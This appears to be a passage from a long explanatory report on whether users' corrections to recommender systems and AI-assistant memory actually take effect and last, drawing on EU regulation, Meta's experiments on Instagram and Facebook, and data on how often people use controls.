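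The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to a standard for corrections. They recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to protect minors under the DSA. Given the relapses on TikTok, a regulator would have to decide what "lasting" means. If a teenager rejects fitness videos and later starts watching them again, it could mean that the rejection still applies, or that it applied only until the teenager's behaviour changed.

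### Whether people can rectify an inference

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. Guidelines on profiling that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 apply this right to the profile itself as well as the data behind it, so people can challenge a category a company has placed them in.

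It is difficult to show that an inference is inaccurate. The guidelines give the example of a medical practice whose software places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The classification may be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate's wrong answers, for example, accurately record what the candidate knew, so the candidate cannot use the GDPR to correct them.

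The entry "likes horror" in Ruth's profile is inaccurate if it means that she enjoys horror, but it may be accurate if it is a prediction that she will finish a horror trailer. Her best option might then be to add a statement that she watched the trailers for someone else. Showing that one number in an embedding is wrong would be harder than showing that this entry is. Even if the company corrected the entry, the right to rectification would not determine how much weight the correction gets in the feed.

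As of November 2026, the Commission was also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that could cover unfair personalisation. It is too early to say whether the act will require users' corrections to last.

### Giving a correction a scope and a duration

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) argues that new rules should specify what a platform commits to when a user makes a correction. "I don't want this recommended" could mean showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month or excluding it until further notice. Platforms should make clear which of these a control does. A month-long pause should last the full month unless the user deliberately ends it, and reading one related article should not count as ending it.

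A correction also needs a clear scope. Trattner gives the example of a reader who wants fewer disaster videos but still wants to follow a local newspaper. A control that treats the newspaper (a source), disasters (a subject) and videos (a style of coverage) as one topic could remove too much. Pausing recommendations about disasters should not stop the reader from finding the newspaper's reports through search. Topics overlap and platforms will sometimes misclassify content, so Trattner wants platforms to show how they have interpreted a request and let the person correct the interpretation.

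The essay proposes three central requirements. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration. People should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others. And platforms should explain how they will choose recommendations afterwards, since other content will replace a removed topic. After a softer request to "show less", a platform could still adapt to what the person watches if it makes this clear.

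On this view, the TikTok relapses do not necessarily show that the platform broke a promise, because "Not interested" has no stated duration. The wording matters because Ruth might press the button expecting a permanent exclusion, while TikTok treats it as a signal that later viewing can outweigh. The same confusion can arise when people write requests in their own words. Facebook introduced controls that accept such requests in October 2026, and Meta says it combines the instructions with its existing signals.

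A strict duration also has drawbacks, because an exclusion that is too broad would stay in force for the whole period unless the person noticed and narrowed it. Liu and colleagues warn that people could also use such controls to shut out political views they disagree with. Offering both pausing and showing less, which Trattner distinguishes, would reduce the first problem because people who are unsure could choose showing less. It would not stop people from shutting out opposing views, which is a reason to keep those views easy to find through search.

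Trattner also wants independent tests of whether excluded topics return early and whether "show less" works compared with a suitable baseline. Cloned accounts could provide the baseline. Researchers could give two accounts the same history of horror videos, pause horror for a month on one, and have both watch an occasional trailer. Any horror recommended to the paused account before the month ended would break the platform's promise. To test "show less", the researchers would use that control instead of the pause and check only whether the account saw less horror than its clone.

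## Platforms' own randomized experiments with editable interests

A platform can randomly assign its real users to different versions of a user control and compare what each group then sees, whereas outside researchers have to imitate users or recruit volunteers. In 2026, Meta published two papers on such experiments, one covering Instagram's editable list of interests and the other covering feedback buttons that update a written profile. The people in these experiments had real viewing histories and made corrections for their own reasons, but Meta decided what to measure and which results to publish.

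### What people can now see and change

Instagram introduced Your Algorithm for Reels, its short-video section, in December 2025, and extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has since updated, people see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic, or add a new one by typing it in, and a change made in Reels, Explore or the main feed applies to all three. A post recommended because of a listed interest carries a label such as "From Running", which people can press to update the preference. The label provides part of what Kay wanted from a scrutable model. It would connect the entry "horror" to the videos that the entry brings into Ruth's feed, but not to the twelve trailers that produced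 the entry.

People can't use the control to ask for fewer ads (Engadget, *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*) or more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

Facebook users can add to or remove from the topics the system thinks they like, or tell a chatbot what they want (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about the post, so a user who rejects a horror trailer could explain that they object to horror and not to trailers. The company says recommendations adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

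Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a tool on Threads, its text-based network, that adjusts a person's feed for three days after they write a public post beginning "Dear Algo". Сизов (2026) reported in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* that since June people have been able to make these requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days. Threads tells people how long a request lasts, as Trattner recommends, but Ruth would have to repeat hers every week to keep horror away. Meta's *User Control* also lists a filter for posts that contain chosen words or emojis, and a 30-day pause on suggested posts in the feed.

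TikTok offers topic sliders and keyword filters, and YouTube offers feedback buttons and an editable watch history. Guo and colleagues observe that consumer controls commonly work on single items, followed accounts or topics the service has defined. Instagram's list, by contrast, lets people add an interest in their own words.

### How Instagram decides what is on the list

CLEAR, the Meta system behind Your Algorithm, first condenses a person's recent activity. It chooses events that cover a range of topics, instead of just the latest ones, and groups related events. A language model then reads this condensed record and proposes interests, such as "horror trailers".

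A language model can propose a plausible interest that nothing in the person's behaviour supports. CLEAR therefore searches the person's history for events that support each proposal, a step the paper calls grounding. One search compares the content of past videos with the proposed interest, and another uses data on which videos the same people engage with. If the same events support two proposals, such as "horror trailers" and "scary film clips", the system can treat the proposals as duplicates.

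Meta chose to require at least three supporting events. In a test against complete profiles written by a language model, this threshold raised the share of correct interests from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the profiles' interests that CLEAR kept fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. A stricter threshold leaves people fewer errors to remove but more missing interests to add.

Grounding would not have helped Ruth, because her twelve horror trailers easily pass the threshold. The check confirms that the behaviour took place, but not why.

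Errors like hers were the most common kind in Meta's review of displayed interests, ahead of passing interests. Another 21% of rejections were for subjects that did not interest the person at all. The 393 reviewers rated 7,261 entries, or about 18 each, so an accuracy of 88.5% means roughly two inaccurate entries per person.

The 88.5% covers only the interests that Instagram displayed, which are the top-ranked part of a larger set that the recommender uses. A separate test suggests that a short list can miss most of a person's interests. Meta's specialised language model wrote ten interests for each person, before grounding. About 81% of them matched interests that the person had confirmed or supplied, but the ten covered only 29% of the person's full list. Ruth can still type "horror" into the box for things she wants to see less of, but she first has to suspect that horror is influencing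 her feed.

### From an edit to a video

Suppose Ruth removes horror from her list and adds hill walking. CLEAR standardises her wording and checks it against the content rules it uses for inferred interests. If an addition breaks those rules, the app shows an error. Otherwise, the system stores both edits as standing instructions that override its inferences.

CLEAR then searches for hill-walking videos using the words "hill walking" and rewrites of them suited to Ruth's profile. It also compares an embedding of the interest with embeddings of videos, and can use a generative model that proposes candidates for a particular person and interest. If Ruth has watched hill-walking videos before, CLEAR can use those as starting points too. Candidates found this way must be on the topic and close to what she has engaged with. This rules out hill-walking videos unlike anything she watches, and off-topic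 videos that suit her, such as baking videos.

The new candidates join the ordinary pool and compete with videos that have much stronger support in Ruth's history, so CLEAR temporarily raises the new candidates' scores. Because this bonus may be too small to change the order, CLEAR can also reserve a few of the top positions for videos that match an interest she recently added.

Promoting every match would fill the feed with hill walking. CLEAR therefore keeps a running count of how much a person has recently seen of each interest, gradually giving older views less weight. If the count halved every day, for example, ten hill-walking videos on Monday would count as five on Tuesday and 2.5 on Wednesday. The system promotes an interest less when its count is high and can look for more of it when the count is low. In a six-day randomized comparison, recalibrating these limits and updating the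 count in real time instead of daily reduced Meta's "flooding-days" metric by 15.4%.

Ruth's reactions to the new videos become part of her ordinary history. If she enjoys them, the main recommender may learn to find hill-walking videos without CLEAR's help. An interest that a user adds by instruction can therefore gradually gain support from the user's reactions.

### Many additions would have found a match anyway

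Instagram's main result is that 79.6% of newly added interests had at least one matching video shown later the same day. The figure is a one-week average across people who added interests and then watched more than ten videos. It does not show how many of those interests would have had a matching video if the system had ignored the addition.

A randomized experiment provides a better measure, in which Meta left CLEAR intact for one group of users and switched off increasing amounts of it across four other groups.

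| What Meta switched off, in order | Further loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for added interests | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters and suppression of unwanted content | No measurable change |
| Special retrieval for added interests | 13.7 points |
| Total | 33.5 points |

About 46% of added interests (79.6 minus 33.5) would probably have received a match without any of these features, which is more than half of the 79.6%. The estimate is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match than the one behind the headline figure.

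A user could easily see one matching video by chance. If 2% of the videos in Ruth's feed were already about hill walking and she watched 30 in a day, her chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. People may also tend to add interests they already watch videos about, which would make a match even more likely.

An effect of 33.5 points is still large. For about one in three added interests, CLEAR delivered a same-day match that the person would not otherwise have received. The effect was slightly larger over the first 16 videos after an edit, with each of the three features accounting for 12 to 13 points. Unlike the simulated tests, this experiment followed real edits through every stage of a working recommender.

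Each feature's measured contribution depends on the order in which Meta removed the features. Meta switched off the higher scores while the special retrieval was still supplying hill-walking videos for those scores to lift. If Meta had switched off retrieval first, the higher scores would probably have had fewer videos to act on, and retrieval would have seemed more important. Guo and colleagues say the breakdown applies only to the order they tested.

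For 82.6% of eligible users with an added interest, videos on added interests made up at least 5% of recommendations, but this includes videos that the ordinary recommender found by itself. A separate AI model watched a sample of the videos that CLEAR had counted as matches and judged 87.2% to be on topic, so some of the same-day matches were probably false.

### Keeping an interest on the list is not enough

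An added interest can stay on the list after it stops affecting the feed. Under an earlier policy, CLEAR stopped looking for videos related to an interest once that interest reached a certain age. Ruth would still have seen "hill walking" on her list, with no sign that the search had stopped.

Meta tested a policy that removes the age limit. It reserves space for recent additions and gives the rest to the interests the person has seen least of lately, as long as those interests meet a minimum level of recent viewing. Over seven days, the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.34% relative to the old policy, which would take a share of 50% to about 54%. The number of days on which people received at least one video on a stated interest rose by 2.43%.

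These gains are modest, and three seconds is a short time. The experiment matters mostly because it shows that a preference can remain stored after its effect fades. An auditor who checked only whether an interest was still on the list would have missed the older policy's failure.

### Removed interests

There is much less evidence on removals. When a person suppresses an interest, CLEAR filters the retrieved candidates using groups of related videos. A horror trailer placed in an unexpected group might get through this filter. Meta therefore tested an additional step that ranks ordinary recommendations lower when they are similar to the suppressed interest.

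Meta randomly assigned users to get either the filter alone or the filter with the additional step. It then measured what share of the suppressed interests still appeared in recommended videos.

| Time after the start of measurement | Reduction from the additional step |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

All of these reductions are relative, and neither the main text nor the appendix on the experiment gives the underlying rates. The published result would be the same whether the additional step cut the share of suppressed interests that reappeared after 28 days from 50% with the filter alone to 38%, or from 5% to 3.8%. Removing an interest would often fail in the first case but almost always work in the second.

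For the same reason, the figures do not show whether removals wear off, only that the additional step was still helping after four weeks. Suppose that, with the filter alone, 20% of suppressed interests reappeared on the same day and 60% at 28 days. The additional step would lower these rates to 17.6% and 45.6%. Its relative benefit would have grown, even though reappearances would have more than doubled among the people who had it.

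It also counts every reappearance alike, so a single horror trailer in a month might count as much as one every evening. Unlike the relapse test on TikTok, the experiment does not separate people who went back to watching the rejected topic from those who did not. If Ruth started seeking out ghost stories again, their return would not necessarily be a failure.

Meta's experiment on additions could also have measured the whole effect of a removal, because it switched off explicit suppression for two of the five groups. Comparing rejected interests between those groups and the others would have given a good estimate of how often such interests return when the system does not act on the rejection. Guo and colleagues report only on added interests for these groups.

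That part of the design also means some Instagram users may have removed an interest without changing their recommendations. They may not have noticed, given the placebo effect that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

### More likes, but more skips

People had mixed reactions to the videos that matched the interests they had added. Guo and colleagues compared these videos with other recommendations to the same users and with videos that people found through Instagram's search.

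| Measure | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% of videos, against 9.90% | 1.9 times the rate |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | 8.4 points fewer |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | 26% more |

People also gave the matching videos 6.44 positive taps for every negative one in Instagram's content controls, compared with 2.95 for other recommendations. But on average, they watched the matching videos for less time.

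This pattern has several possible explanations. Ruth might like a hill-walking video because she approves of the subject, then scroll on because the video bores her. CLEAR may also find videos that fit the topic before it has learned which ones suit her. The videos could be shorter, which would lower the viewing time even if people watched them to the end. A label such as "From Running" might encourage likes by reminding people that they asked for the topic.

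Meta did not randomize which videos counted as matches, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that additions made people use Instagram less. If additions did reduce viewing time, a platform that judged them by viewing time would have a reason to weaken them, even though in Kleinberg and colleagues' model extra viewing can be worthless to the viewer.

### Better buttons with and without a better feed

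*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, which can update a written profile from typed requests, speech or button presses. A language model combines each new request with the existing profile, merging duplicates, strengthening recurring preferences, removing contradictions and adding related interests. When someone states a new interest, the system also starts fetching suitable candidates for the feed in the background.

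A smaller language model then scores how well each candidate fits the profile. It gives a positive score to a post that matches a stated interest and a negative score to one that matches a stated dislike. The system discards any post that scores below a fixed threshold and ranks the rest by

α × fit with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

where α sets how much the profile counts.

Discarding posts before combining the scores can change which post ranks first. Suppose a horror trailer has a fit of −0.8 and predicted engagement of 0.9, while a hill-walking documentary has 0.6 and 0.5. If α is 0.2, the trailer's combined score is −0.16 + 0.72 = 0.56 and the documentary's is 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52, so the trailer ranks first despite Ruth's stated dislike. A fit threshold of −0.5 would remove the trailer, and the documentary would rank first.

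This protection works only when the language model judges the fit correctly. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, it was right 95.8% of the time. That figure overstates how well the model judges fit, because most posts don't match a person's stated preferences. The published precision and recall imply that only about 87 of the examples were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right 91.5% of the time. They also imply that the model recognised about 65 of the 87 matches.

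Xu and colleagues also checked whether the platform's ordinary predictions already reflected what people had said they wanted. The 90th percentile of the predicted probability that a user would press "Show Less" was 0.208 for posts that matched the person's stated preferences and 0.199 for posts that did not, so the prediction barely distinguished the two groups. But a post can fail to match a profile without being unwelcome. If Ruth's profile mentions only baking and hill walking, a good comedy doesn't match it, but she would have no reason to reject it.

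The live experiment tested only the system's feedback buttons, not its typed requests or visible profile. It ran for several months among adults in the United States and Canada. The control group had only fixed buttons, such as one for reporting spam. Other participants also had buttons that a language model wrote for each post, naming a subtopic or style of content. When both kinds appeared together, the post-specific buttons received 76% of the presses.

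For one group, Meta introduced the new buttons without the system that acts on the answers. Another group had the full system.

| Change relative to the ordinary feed | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The new buttons alone led people to use the control more but did not significantly improve their feeds. The buttons-only group is close to the sham-control comparison missing from the Letterboxd study.

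The drop in dislikes probably came from the system acting on the feedback. If people had just pressed the new buttons instead of "Dislike", the count would have fallen without the feed improving. But the group with the buttons alone could do the same, and their dislikes barely changed.

The reduction was small, with about 973 disliked posts under the full system for every 1,000 in the ordinary feed. If that average includes the many people who never pressed a button, the benefit to those who did could be considerably larger, but Xu and colleagues do not report that group's results separately. They acknowledge that most people rarely use such controls and will mainly get the ordinary ranking.

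The paper also mentions that the experiment lasted longer than the system's "semantic memory retention window", which suggests that stated preferences eventually lapse. It does not give the length of that window or track individual corrections over time. Ruth's stated dislike of horror might have improved her feed for a while, then disappeared from her profile even though she never withdrew it.

### How far to trust company results

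Random assignment makes some of these findings quite strong. Instagram chose at random which users had the full system, so it is very unlikely that those who received more videos on their added interests just happened to be more interested in them. Only a platform can run such an experiment on its entire recommender, with its real users' histories and habits.

Statistical significance is less informative at this scale. With enough users, Meta can detect a 0.16% increase in the consumption of new interests, but nobody would notice a change that small in their own feed. The size of an effect and the baseline rate matter more, but for removals Guo and colleagues report only the relative change.

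A company can also mislead readers by publishing only some of its figures, even if they are accurate. The paper on CLEAR describes its comparison with other recommendations as "selected levels and contrasts". It reports how often additions succeed in absolute terms but not how often removals fail. Neither paper reports whether people felt more satisfied, used the app more or less overall, or regretted their corrections. Meta may have measured some of these outcomes, and readers cannot check whether it left out unfavourable ones.

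Meta published some results that reflect poorly on its systems, including a higher skip rate, shorter viewing time and no significant improvement from new buttons alone. This makes it less likely that Meta chose its results to look good. However, the papers don't report how often removed interests reappear, which would be among the most useful figures for someone deciding whether to rely on a removal.

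The company also has a commercial interest in these controls. According to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), customisable feeds let platforms increase engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume. That interest matches Ruth's when she asks for hill walking and watches more of it, but it may conflict with hers if she asks to remove the horror videos that keep her scrolling at night. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a post reproduced by Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that people feel less agency as software gets better at predicting what they want. He also wrote that feeds full of recommendations have worked, and that the major apps would be much less important without them.

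Neither paper also shows whether access to an editable list improves people's feeds over a year. Meta's experiments randomized the features that act on edits, not access to the list itself. The longest follow-up of particular corrections lasted 28 days, longer than many platform tests but too short for Ruth's tastes to change much or for her to forget what she had suppressed. To find out, Meta could give the list to some users a year later than others and survey both groups at intervals. It could also publish how often rejected interests return, with separate rates for people who resumed watching them and people who did not. Outside researchers could then check those rates with cloned accounts.

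## How often people make corrections

A correction helps only the person who makes it, unless the platform also learns from it. The overall benefit of a control therefore depends on how many people use it. Published usage figures are scarce and easy to misread.

Figures on how often people make corrections can measure three things: the share of people who have ever used a control, the share who used it in a given month, or the number of corrections per item seen. Suppose every user of a video app watches 4,623 videos a month and rejects one in 10,000, at random. The chance that a user rejects at least one video that month is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁶²³, or about 37%. The platform could truthfully report that over a third of its users corrected their feeds last month, or that its users as a whole rejected 0.01% of the videos they saw.

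### What the figures count

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised, most platforms said that a single-digit percentage of their users actively use controls other than following accounts. The summary also collects figures from research and internal company documents. Other figures come from logs. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of viewing in 2022 on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) tracked 3,005 established MovieLens users for up to five months after the site let them switch between recommendation algorithms. A later MovieLens study by Sun and colleagues includes a figure for editing written summaries.

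| Action | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switching algorithm on MovieLens | Users who did so at least once during the study | 24.9% |
| Editing a written summary on MovieLens | Active users who did so in eight weeks | 12% |
| Leaving Twitter's algorithmic feed | All users who opted out, 2022 | 1–10% |
| Hiding like counts on a Meta service | Users who turned the option on | 0.72% |
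| Pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report" on Kuaishou | Users who did so in one month | 29% |
| Pressing either button on Kuaishou | Videos flagged by those users | Under 1 in 1,000 for 60% of them |
| Reacting negatively on Facebook | Negative reactions compared with positive ones | 0.5% |

Kuaishou's 29% may still be consistent with the workshop's estimate, because it counts anyone who pressed a button even once, and the users studied watched an average of 7,417 videos each, or roughly 240 a day. Someone who watched the median number of videos, 4,623, and flagged fewer than one in 1,000 would have pressed a button at most four times that month. The 29% also includes reports, which may concern harmful content rather than personal taste.

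Volunteers in studies make corrections much more often. The people who tried Slokom and Bellogin's film recommender rejected at least 79 titles, or about 42 per 1,000 recommendations.

The MovieLens switch shows why a low monthly rate can be misleading, although it changed how the site calculated recommendations rather than what it had recorded about a person's tastes. Half of the people who switched did so for the first time within ten minutes and for the last time within 18 hours. By the second month, most of them would have counted as inactive. Yet 72% of them had settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with, so they were still benefiting. People need to make a lasting correction only once but have to keep repeating one that wears off, so frequent use can be a sign that a control works badly.

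### What companies disclose

In Meta's detailed results on what happens after people edit their interests on Instagram, Guo and colleagues do not report what share of users make an edit. Xu and colleagues say few people offer such input but give no number. The evidence here includes no company figures on how often people use the controls on Threads, TikTok, YouTube or Spotify, or ad-preference pages, though such figures may exist.

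In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on how often people switch to a feed without profiling, give explicit feedback or change other recommender settings, according to DSA Observatory. The Commission also plans to gather evidence on how many people choose the less personalised ads that Meta agreed to offer in the EU, as it announced in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025).

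Platforms' annual risk assessments and audits under the DSA are another place to look. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets people search these documents with an AI assistant. It would be useful if the documents included a standard disclosure of all three rates for each control.

### Why most people leave the controls alone

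Satisfaction with the recommendations explains part of the pattern. Ekstrand and colleagues assigned each person a starting algorithm at random, and people given the weakest one, which wasn't personalised, were the most likely to switch. If the three groups were about equal in size, the published counts imply that roughly 30% of them switched, compared with 20% of those who started with the algorithm that proved most popular. Worse recommendations probably led more people to switch, although the label "non-personalized", which anyone who opened the menu would have seen, may also have prompted some of them. Still, about 70% of the people who started with the weakest algorithm never switched.

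Most people probably have something to correct. If the errors in Guo and colleagues' review of Instagram's lists were spread at random, only about 11% of people would have had no errors among their 18 or so interests (0.885¹⁸). Errors probably cluster in some people's lists, so the share of people with no errors is likely to be higher. A wrong entry also may not affect the feed enough to bother anyone.

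Data on hiding like counts give a better idea of how many people are content with what they have. According to a 2021 internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they were shown by default, but 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default. If the two groups were otherwise similar, about 65% of people wanted to see the counts enough to change the setting, fewer than 1% wanted to hide them enough to change it, and about 34% kept whichever default they were given. Some of that 34% had no preference. Others may have had one but not known about the setting or not bothered to change it.

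Satisfaction may explain more about how often people choose feeds without profiling. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). His company has an interest in discouraging such feeds, and Australia was considering whether to make platforms offer them. People who dislike a chronological feed may still want to correct the profiled one.

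Many people don't know that controls exist or what they do, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). This probably stops many dissatisfied people from making corrections. In Liu and colleagues' YouTube survey, most people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested" had used it. Telling people about a control only partly solves the problem. MovieLens showed everyone in the study a notice about the switch, but three-quarters never used the switch.

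Some controls are also hard to find. According to Instagram, its Your Algorithm control is behind an icon of two lines with hearts in the corner of Reels and Explore. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company was testing other ways to reach it. Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF (2025) complained that Meta had made it counter-intuitive to choose its feed without profiling and had prevented people from setting that feed as their default.

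The Dutch case about that feed led Meta to change the design in January 2026, but about 4% of users still had the old one until at least mid-March, according to DSA Observatory. If Meta chose those users at random, comparing how many people in each group used the option would show how much the old design had discouraged people from using it.

The best evidence on effort comes from Mozilla's experiment, in which a one-click button roughly doubled the amount of feedback. De Toni and colleagues suspect that effort also matters on Kuaishou, where flagging a video takes several taps. Nearly 9% of the users who gave feedback let at least one video pass the first time, then flagged it when it appeared again. However, many had probably not seen enough to object the first time, when they watched these videos for an average of half a second, compared with almost 11 seconds the second time.

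People may also give up on controls that seem to do nothing, which is how many of Mozilla's survey participants saw YouTube's controls. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three versions of a tool for building Bluesky feeds. The versions with more controls did not necessarily feel like more work. People's experiences depended more on whether they could check and fix the results. The study is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that showing people what their correction changed could matter as much as reducing the number of taps it takes.

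*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) raises another possibility, that people sense something is wrong with a feed but can't say what they would change. Ruth might find her feed gloomy for weeks before she connects this with the horror trailers.

Any count of button presses understates how often people correct their feeds, because some people do so without using a control. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they marked posts "Not interested", and 14 described deliberately opening posts to influence what they would see. If someone skips every horror trailer to see fewer of them, the platform's log looks the same as if they were bored.

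A platform could distinguish between several of these explanations with one experiment that randomly assigns users to four groups. The first group would see no change, the second would get a notice about a control, the third would get the same notice and a one-tap version of the control, and the fourth would get all of that and also see what changed after each tap. If the main obstacle were that users didn't know about the control, use would rise most between the first and second groups. If it were the effort required, use would rise most between the second and third. If it were doubt that the control worked, users in the fourth group would be more likely than those in the third to use it again. The platform could then ask users who still made no corrections whether they were satisfied or just didn't know what to ask for.

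### What one user in a hundred can change

Suppose a video app has 100,000 users, and each sees 200 unwanted videos a month. A control removes 80% of these for anyone who uses it, but only 1% of users do. Each of those 1,000 people sees 160 fewer unwanted videos a month, which they would notice. Across the app, the monthly total falls by only 0.8%, from 20 million to 19.84 million.

| Scenario | Unwanted videos avoided | Reduction across the app |
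|---|---|---|
| 1% of people use the control | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| 10% use it | 1,600,000 | 8% |
| 1% use it, and their corrections spare everyone else 1% of unwanted videos | 358,000 | 1.8% |
| Nobody uses it, but a better default removes 5% for everyone | 1,000,000 | 5% |

In this example, a slightly better default does more good than an excellent control that people rarely use. The second and third rows show two ways to narrow the gap.

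Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform increased use of its controls tenfold from a low base. They describe three techniques that platforms have tried: introducing new users to the controls, prompting people at certain points in a session, and placing controls on each item. The additional users may have less to correct than people who found the controls on their own, so the 8% in the table is probably optimistic. Prompts also interrupt people who are already satisfied.

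Good timing could reduce that burden. Engadget reported that Instagram marked the new year by inviting people to highlight three topics for their "2026 algorithm", but that timing is unrelated to when a feed goes wrong. Xu and colleagues propose asking people about their preferences at important moments of change. For Ruth, that would be the morning after the trailers, when the app could ask whether she wanted more horror or had been watching for someone else.

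Some workshop participants hoped that an AI assistant would encourage more people to say what they want. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences.

### When rare corrections help other people

A platform can also use corrections to train a model that predicts what other people will dislike. Facebook did this with light forms of negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. When it added the model's predictions to its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Negative reactions were extremely rare on Facebook, but the predictions could improve the ranking even for people who never gave any.

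This works best for faults that most people would recognise, such as clickbait. Ruth's rejection of horror is weak evidence about what a stranger wants, and a system that applied it too widely would hide horror films from people who love them. Rejections can also have too little influence on a model. *CoNRec* (2026) notes that in existing models, long records of positive behaviour tend to outweigh the much rarer negative signals, even though the negative signals matter disproportionately to people's experience.

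People can exploit this influence over other people's feeds. A 2019 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms have responded by limiting how much these signals count, and have explored scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are.

A control can also be worth having because a few people badly need it. Diet videos are harmless to many viewers but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. If one person in a thousand used a control to remove them, the average feed would hardly change, and an experiment that measured only the average would probably show no effect. Before removing a control as unpopular, a platform should therefore measure its effect on the people who use it and on those most exposed to the content.

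### Who makes corrections, and who depends on the defaults

People who use controls tend to be more active in other ways. Among MovieLens users whom Ekstrand and colleagues could follow for at least a month, 83.4% of those who switched algorithms came back a week or more later, compared with 54.5% of those who didn't. Switching may have encouraged some of them to return, but keen users were probably also more likely to try switching. In the later MovieLens study, people who edited their summaries also viewed far more films than those who didn't.

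Meta found in internal research that young users rarely changed their settings, and some said trying to change their notifications was overwhelming. A platform that learned only from corrections would learn little about such people. It might also make their feeds worse by assuming everyone shares the tastes of its most active users.

The people who most need a correction may be the least able to make one. Someone with an eating disorder might keep watching diet videos and never ask for fewer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed 5% of users watched. Such a change doesn't rely on those users to recognise the problem and act on it, as an optional control would.

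A well-designed default can also prevent ordinary errors. If the app gave little weight to a single evening's viewing, Ruth would have little to correct. Defaults like this can also help people who never open an AI assistant's memory settings.

Where people's values differ, a platform may do better to ask than to choose a default. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present feeds with and without profiling equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and respect their choice. The platform should also stop collecting data to profile someone while they use the feed without profiling. Someone who chose that feed once would then not have to keep correcting a preference model that the platform was still building.

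## Correcting what AI assistants remember and infer

An AI assistant's memory is also a preference model. Like the written profiles in some recommenders, most of it is in ordinary language, so people who find it can usually tell whether it is right. But assistants often keep the same fact in several places, and a correction may change only one copy.

Suppose Ruth was a vegetarian for ten years. She told her assistant so in 2024 and has since asked it for dozens of meat-free recipes. In October 2026 she starts eating meat again and wants her meal plans to include it.

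### Where assistants keep a fact

The simplest kind of memory is a saved note. When OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, the assistant wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, these notes tended to become outdated.

Assistants can also write summaries. ChatGPT uses a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", to keep a summary of the user up to date from many past conversations. The process can save facts without being asked and update them as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, used to summarise conversations after they ended. It now saves short files on individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in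 it*.

A third method is to search past conversations when they seem relevant. Google's Gemini can extend the search to connected apps such as Gmail and Google Photos. As Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a person's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude more than the model can read at once, so the system must select the pieces that seem useful.

Finally, users can write standing instructions. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Always give me vegetarian recipes."

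Ruth's assistant might therefore have a note that she is vegetarian, a summary that mentions her meat-free cooking, dozens of old recipe chats, and an instruction she wrote two years ago and forgot.

### What users can see, edit and delete

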